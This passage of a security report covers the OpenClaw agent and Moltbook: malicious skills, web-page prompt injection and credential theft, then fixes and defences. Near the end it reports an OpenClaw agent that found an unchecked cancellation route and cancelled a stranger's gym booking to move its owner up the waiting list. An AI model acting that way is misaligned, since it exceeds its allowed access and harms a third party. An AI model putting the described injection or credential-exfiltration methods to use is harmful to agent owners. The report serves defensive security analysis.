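Windows users downloaded the malware in a password-protected archive, which antivirus software could not scan. It recorded keystrokes and could capture API keys and other credentials. Mac users copied a command from a web page, and the command downloaded Atomic Stealer, a program that criminals rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. Atomic Stealer collects saved passwords, browser data, Telegram sessions, cryptocurrency wallets and the keys that programmers use to log in to servers. The attacks did not depend on prompt injection, since a person who followed the instructions by hand would have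 installed the same malware.

Six skills worked differently. Two prediction-market tools worked as advertised, but a line hidden in their code gave the attacker remote control of the computer whenever someone ran a search. Three others used a fake authentication program. The last and simplest, a supposed weather tool, targeted the agent's own credentials most directly, by reading OpenClaw's environment settings file and sending the contents to an outside web address.

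By 16 February Koi had found 824 malicious skills, more than double its earlier count, but their share had fallen to about 8% because ClawHub had grown to more than 10,700 skills. Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, cites a higher estimate from the security company Bitdefender, which classed about 17% of the skills it analysed as malicious. Bitdefender examined its own selection of skills, so the two shares aren't directly comparable.

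Trend Micro, another security company, separately found skills that spread Atomic Stealer, many of which Koi had listed. ClawHub had removed them by then, but copies remained in its code repository on GitHub and on other skill sites.

Criminals clearly used this method, but Koi counted only the skills, so its research did not establish how many victims there were. ClawHub's download figures were not a reliable guide either, because O'Reilly had shown that an author could easily inflate them.

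In another demonstration that MITRE recorded, researchers at the security company HiddenLayer hid a prompt injection in a web page instead of a skill. When an OpenClaw agent read the page, it ran a script that added lasting instructions to its future prompts, and the researchers could then send it new commands from a remote server. MITRE marks some of the techniques in its OpenClaw investigation as "realized", meaning that attackers have used them in practice, though not necessarily against OpenClaw.

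### A documented theft

The clearest documented theft of OpenClaw credentials came from an ordinary malware infection. Hudson Rock, a company that tracks stolen data, found one victim whose computer was infected with an infostealer, a type of malware that searches for valuable files and sends them to a criminal. The stolen material included the gateway token, the agent's personality file, and the private key that identified the victim's device to OpenClaw. The malware also took memory files, which probably held daily logs of the victim's activities, private messages and calendar entries.

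The malware collected certain types of files and folders with certain names, which often contain secrets, and OpenClaw's folder matched. Alon Gal, Hudson Rock's chief technology officer, told The Hacker News (2026) that it was probably a variant of Vidar, an infostealer on sale to criminals since 2018. It had no function specific to OpenClaw, but Hudson Rock expected malware developers to add such functions soon.

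Hudson Rock did not explain how the infection began, so nothing connects it to a malicious skill or to the token flaw. The thief could have used the stolen gateway token to log in remotely only if the victim's gateway was reachable from the internet. Hudson Rock also warned that the device key could help a thief impersonate the victim's device, but it did not report that anyone had used the token or the key.

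## Later repairs and the lessons drawn

Meta bought Moltbook in March, and a non-profit foundation took over OpenClaw in July, both within months of the exposures. OpenClaw's repairs are much easier to follow than Moltbook's because its developers publish their code and list their changes.

### OpenClaw outgrows its author

Steinberger had called OpenClaw an unfinished hobby project that most non-technical people should not install. A maintainer known as Shadow warned that it was far too dangerous for anyone who could not use a command line. The warnings did little to slow demand. *ASTELD*, a paper on classifying AI agents (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026), reports that the project gained 60,000 GitHub stars, a rough measure of popularity, within four days of going viral. By late April it had more than 360,000.

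In its first months, OpenClaw had no steering committee, security response team or required code review for new skills. In February, its developers began checking ClawHub uploads with VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service. On 14 February, Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI and that a foundation would look after the project. According to TechSpot, OpenClaw moved to the foundation in July.

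Researchers kept finding flaws in the meantime. Li and colleagues report that a public tracker gained nine entries on OpenClaw between 18 and 21 March. The increase coincided with the change in governance, but it may only mean that more people were looking for flaws. OSV's *CVE-2026-59261* (2026), published in July in a database of open-source flaws, describes another way to expose credentials. A settings file in the agent's working folder could override the credentials for the owner's model provider. Version 2026.5.28 fixed the flaw.

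In its announcement of version 2.0, OpenClaw counts 106 releases in 230 days, most of them within a day or two of the one before. Releasing this often makes repairs available quickly, but only owners who update benefit. TechSpot reports complaints in July that the gateway sometimes failed to start after an update, which gives affected owners a good reason to put off the next one.

### Version 2.0

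Version 2.0 came out on 30 August after nearly seven weeks without a release. It contained about half of all the code contributions the project had ever accepted. The developers set out to simplify installation and rebuild the control panel, but found they had to rework most of the program to do it.

Some of the changes directly address January's failures. According to *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* (Pogorelec, 2026), setup now stops if it would put OpenClaw on a network without authentication. OpenClaw had already dropped its general no-authentication mode in January, but it can still be used without a password in some cases. The *v2026.8.1* release notes include a fix for programs on the owner's own computer that connect without one.

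After the first repair of the token leak, an owner who carelessly confirmed a hostile gateway address could still have sent it the token. The control panel now clears the old gateway's password before connecting to a different one and ties a saved token to its own gateway's address, so a careless confirmation should give away much less.

The largest change is to how the agent uses its own credentials. In January, Ana's agent could open a file containing a key, which put the key into the text the model read. In version 2.0, the agent can request a credential, and Ana types it into a masked field outside the chat. When a command needs the key, the gateway inserts it into the outgoing web request, but only if Ana has approved the destination. The model never receives the key, so a prompt injection can't make the model reveal it.

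The release notes list gaps in this protection. It covers only encrypted web requests from commands that run on the gateway's machine and follow its proxy settings, so it excludes commands in containers or on other computers. Ana can also mark a value as readable by the agent, and any command that receives that value can print it or send it elsewhere.

OpenClaw's new secret store doesn't encrypt its contents. It relies on file permissions, which offer little protection against malware running under Ana's account, as in the theft that Hudson Rock documented. The Register, a technology news site, criticised this in its review of the release. Owners can keep their credentials in a password manager such as 1Password instead, but they then have to set up another program.

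The Register also objected that sandboxing, which confines the agent's commands to an isolated environment, remained off by default. It concluded that version 2.0 made OpenClaw easier for more people to install but did not make it secure by default. This criticism is fair, because Steinberger's early warning to non-technical users is weaker now that the installer looks for a ChatGPT or Claude log-in on the user's computer and offers to use it.

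Version 2.0 also lets several people work in one agent session. Its developers warn that the sharing permissions are not a security boundary, so they suit colleagues who already trust one another.

### Moltbook under Meta

In February Moltbook introduced a test meant to keep humans from posting. Before a post appears, the poster must quickly solve a lobster-themed maths problem written in scrambled text, which a language model can read much faster than a person. Someone can still write a script that passes the problem to a model and returns the answer, so a correct answer shows only that a model was involved. The test would not have protected the keys in the database.

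Meta bought Moltbook on 10 March for an undisclosed price and brought its team into Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's AI division. By early June the site claimed about 2.9 million registered agents, of which 206,839, or about 7%, had a verified human owner. The registration total is therefore still a poor guide to how many agents are active.

### Official responses

The Dutch data protection authority published a warning about OpenClaw in February. In March the Chinese government restricted its use at state agencies, state-owned companies and banks, citing the risk of leaks and unauthorised deletion of data. At the same time, several local governments in China's technology and manufacturing centres were announcing measures to build an industry around OpenClaw.

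Banning OpenClaw from office computers keeps the agent away from an employer's files and internal network, but it doesn't protect people who run it at home. Home users and hobbyists made up a large part of OpenClaw's early users.

### What users and developers reported

The widest survey of OpenClaw's problems is *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email*, by Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026) of York University in Canada. They searched more than 25,000 Reddit posts from January to July and 358 reports labelled as security issues in OpenClaw's GitHub repository. They kept 162 posts and 180 GitHub issues that described a concrete concern, and matched each to one or more entries in a standard catalogue of software weaknesses, which gave 521 matches.

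| Type of weakness | Example | Matches | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access control | A control panel open to strangers, or an agent that sends messages its owner never authorised | 184 | 35.3% |
| Exposure of data | Keys or chats that turn up in logs or replies | 96 | 18.4% |
| Injection | An email whose text the agent obeys, or input that the program fails to check | 87 | 16.7% |
| Unsafe execution | A skill that runs malicious code | 61 | 11.7% |
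| Handling of secrets | Log-ins kept as plain text | 35 | 6.7% |
| Network | A gateway that accepts connections from anywhere | 22 | 4.2% |
| Use of resources | An agent that retries a failed task all night at its owner's expense | 18 | 3.5% |
| Monitoring | No record of what the agent did | 18 | 3.5% |

The shares measure what people reported, not confirmed exploits. One of the Reddit posts repeats the January news that more than 900 gateways were exposed, so a single well-known incident could be counted several times. The injection figure also covers more than prompt injection. The Reddit posts in that group are mostly about prompt injection, while the GitHub issues are more often about ordinary failures to check input.

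### Old flaws or new ones

O'Reilly said in February that experienced developers had always overlooked the kinds of mistakes he found. By contrast, MITRE's investigation that month described "entirely new exploit execution paths" that traditional security models do not cover, and listed seven attack techniques as new.

They are largely describing different stages of an attack. The entry points were mostly old kinds of flaw: a database without access rules, a login page open to the internet, and a program that failed to check where a connection came from. The attacks that can follow are less familiar. MITRE points out that OpenClaw stored web pages, its owner's commands and the output of skills in the same memory, with no record of how far to trust each. An instruction planted on a web page could therefore stay in memory after the visit and later look like part of the agent's own notes. A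 malicious skill doesn't have to break into anything, since it can instruct the agent to act.

Akhond and colleagues lean towards MITRE's view. They regard plain-text secrets and open networks as familiar problems with known fixes, and argue that access control, injection and unsafe execution are harder to fix in an agent because the model selects which tools to use. Those three groups make up almost 64% of their matches. That figure overstates how much is new, because the access-control group includes open control panels and weak passwords, which have little to do with language models.

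The documented crimes support O'Reilly's view. Most of the malicious skills on ClawHub were used to trick people into installing conventional malware, and the theft that Hudson Rock traced resulted from an ordinary infection. Researchers have demonstrated the newer attacks, but there is much less evidence that criminals have used them against OpenClaw users. Conventional precautions would probably have prevented most of what went wrong in January and February, although none reliably stops prompt injection.

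### Making the safe setting the default

Turning on row-level security (RLS) from the start would have kept strangers out of Moltbook's tables. Wiz proposes that AI assistants turn it on whenever they create a Supabase database. The developer then has to write access rules before the site will work, which is a nuisance in a weekend project, but one the developer notices at once.

OpenClaw's exposed panels are a harder case, because the gateway already accepted only local connections by default. Owners changed the setting to reach their agents from elsewhere. A good default has to come with a safe way to do what people want to do, or they will switch it off. The check in version 2.0 helps by blocking open network access without authentication, but it can't catch a badly configured reverse proxy that the owner adds after setup.

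Sandboxing by default would restrict users more, because an agent confined to a container cannot freely use the owner's files and programs, and many people install it for that access. Li and colleagues argue that the features that opened OpenClaw to non-technical users, such as its broad access to the computer and its open registry of skills, also created its worst weaknesses. None of the eight agent systems they compared both ran on the owner's machine and had security fit for a large company, though eight systems are too few to show that the combination is impossible.

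### Fewer and narrower credentials

Narrow credentials would have limited what an intruder found behind an exposed panel, though they would not have closed the panel itself. One Reddit user in the York study recommended giving an agent its own GitHub token that can only propose changes to code. A thief with that token could submit bad proposals but could not alter the project directly, and the owner could revoke the token without affecting any other account.

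Auth0, a company that sells log-in services, argues for a separate connection to each service, so that cancelling the agent's access to GitHub leaves the calendar working. It also describes restricting each credential to its own service's web addresses, so that a malicious skill that obtained a Gmail token could send it only to Google. Auth0 has a commercial interest in this advice, but the reasoning holds regardless. Even if someone steals a credential that was encrypted in storage, narrow permissions limit the damage.

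This takes the owner time to set up, and it prevents the agent from doing some tasks. The agent that Willison described in January, which found an OpenAI key and used it to transcribe a voice message, would have had to stop and ask. The researcher Colin Shea-Blymyer told Fortune (2026) that agents become more fun and interesting, but also more dangerous, as they get more access.

Some credentials are also hard to make safe by limiting their permissions. If Ana's agent can read her mail but not send it, a thief with its token can't email her contacts from her account, but can still read her password-reset messages.

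### Limits on skills and outside text

Skills acted with the agent's full powers, so O'Reilly's test skill could run code on a user's computer, as could the fake weather tool on ClawHub that sent away OpenClaw's settings file. If each skill had received only the permissions it needed, a weather tool would have had no access to that file. Limiting permissions would not have helped the people who copied a command from a web page and ran it themselves.

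OpenClaw 2.0 is a partial fix. Before installing an outside plugin, a package of code that extends OpenClaw, it shows the owner which permissions the plugin requests, and it asks again if an update requests more. Plugins the owner had already enabled keep their existing access. OpenClaw also labels text from web pages and other outside sources as untrusted before the model reads it. Its developers acknowledge that hostile text can still influence the model, so the label does not replace limits on what the agent can do afterwards.

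Some experimental evidence supports putting the limits in the software around the model. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes 205 test attacks against OpenClaw and five related products. When both ran the same model, Kimi K2.5, attacks that tried to spread to other machines succeeded 8.33% of the time on OpenClaw and 66.67% of the time on KimiClaw, a related service from Moonshot AI. The researchers attribute the gap to KimiClaw's deeper use of tools and looser controls.

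The choice of model also mattered. Attempts to send data out of OpenClaw succeeded 20% of the time with Kimi K2.5 and never with GPT-5.4 Mini. The reported percentages probably rest on very few cases, since one and eight successes out of 12 would give 8.33% and 66.67%. The gap between the two products is still large enough to take seriously, but the exact rates are unreliable.

Approval prompts are the most direct way to limit an agent, but also the most tiresome. MITRE recommends human approval for an agent's actions and restrictions on its tools when it handles untrusted data. An agent that sorts mail every half hour is of little use if it has to wait for its owner each time. Version 2.0 lets an owner approve a recurring task once and withdraw the approval later. It also ties a script's approval to its exact contents, so nobody can swap in a different script afterwards.

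### Full audits and new keys

With a full list of its unprotected tables, Moltbook would have avoided most of its four rounds of repairs. Wiz is less critical and describes repeated rounds of hardening as common on new platforms. Moltbook was right to secure the table of keys first, since an audit shouldn't delay an urgent repair, but it could have checked the other tables at the same time.

Replacing the keys was as important as closing access to the exposed tables, but locking out every agent was a serious drawback for a site whose appeal lies in constant activity. A service can make such a lockout less disruptive by recording a verified way to contact each owner before it issues a key.

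OpenClaw lets users replace the keys in its settings with references to a safer store. Its documentation warns that this limits the damage from a break-in only after the user has moved every supported credential and an audit finds no plain-text copies. Version 2.0 also makes it easier to cut off a stolen device identity, because removing a device or pairing it again ends its old access.

### Whether AI tools can check access rules

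Wiz wrote in February that AI tools did not yet reason about access controls on a developer's behalf. By August an OpenClaw agent had found a missing access control in a gym booking system, after an Australian man asked it to get him into a class. According to a transcript quoted by Willison (2026) in *11 posts tagged “openclaw”*, the agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, noticed that the system did not check who was cancelling a reservation. It tested this by cancelling the reservation of the person at the head of the waiting list, which moved its owner from fourth place to third.

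This was the same kind of mistake as Moltbook's, in which a server let a stranger change somebody else's record. AI systems can recognise this kind of mistake, and Ethiack's testing tool had already found OpenClaw's token leak in January. Wiz's remark is no longer accurate as a statement about what the models can do.

Its narrower point may still be right. A model that finds a missing check while looking for a way into a gym class may leave out the same check when someone asks it to build a booking site without mentioning security. The gym case doesn't show how often that happens. Wiz prefers building the checks into the tools to discouraging vibe coding, and O'Reilly likewise wanted newcomers to learn security rather than stay away. Some of the tooling already exists, since a coding assistant could run Supabase's automated checker before a site goes live.
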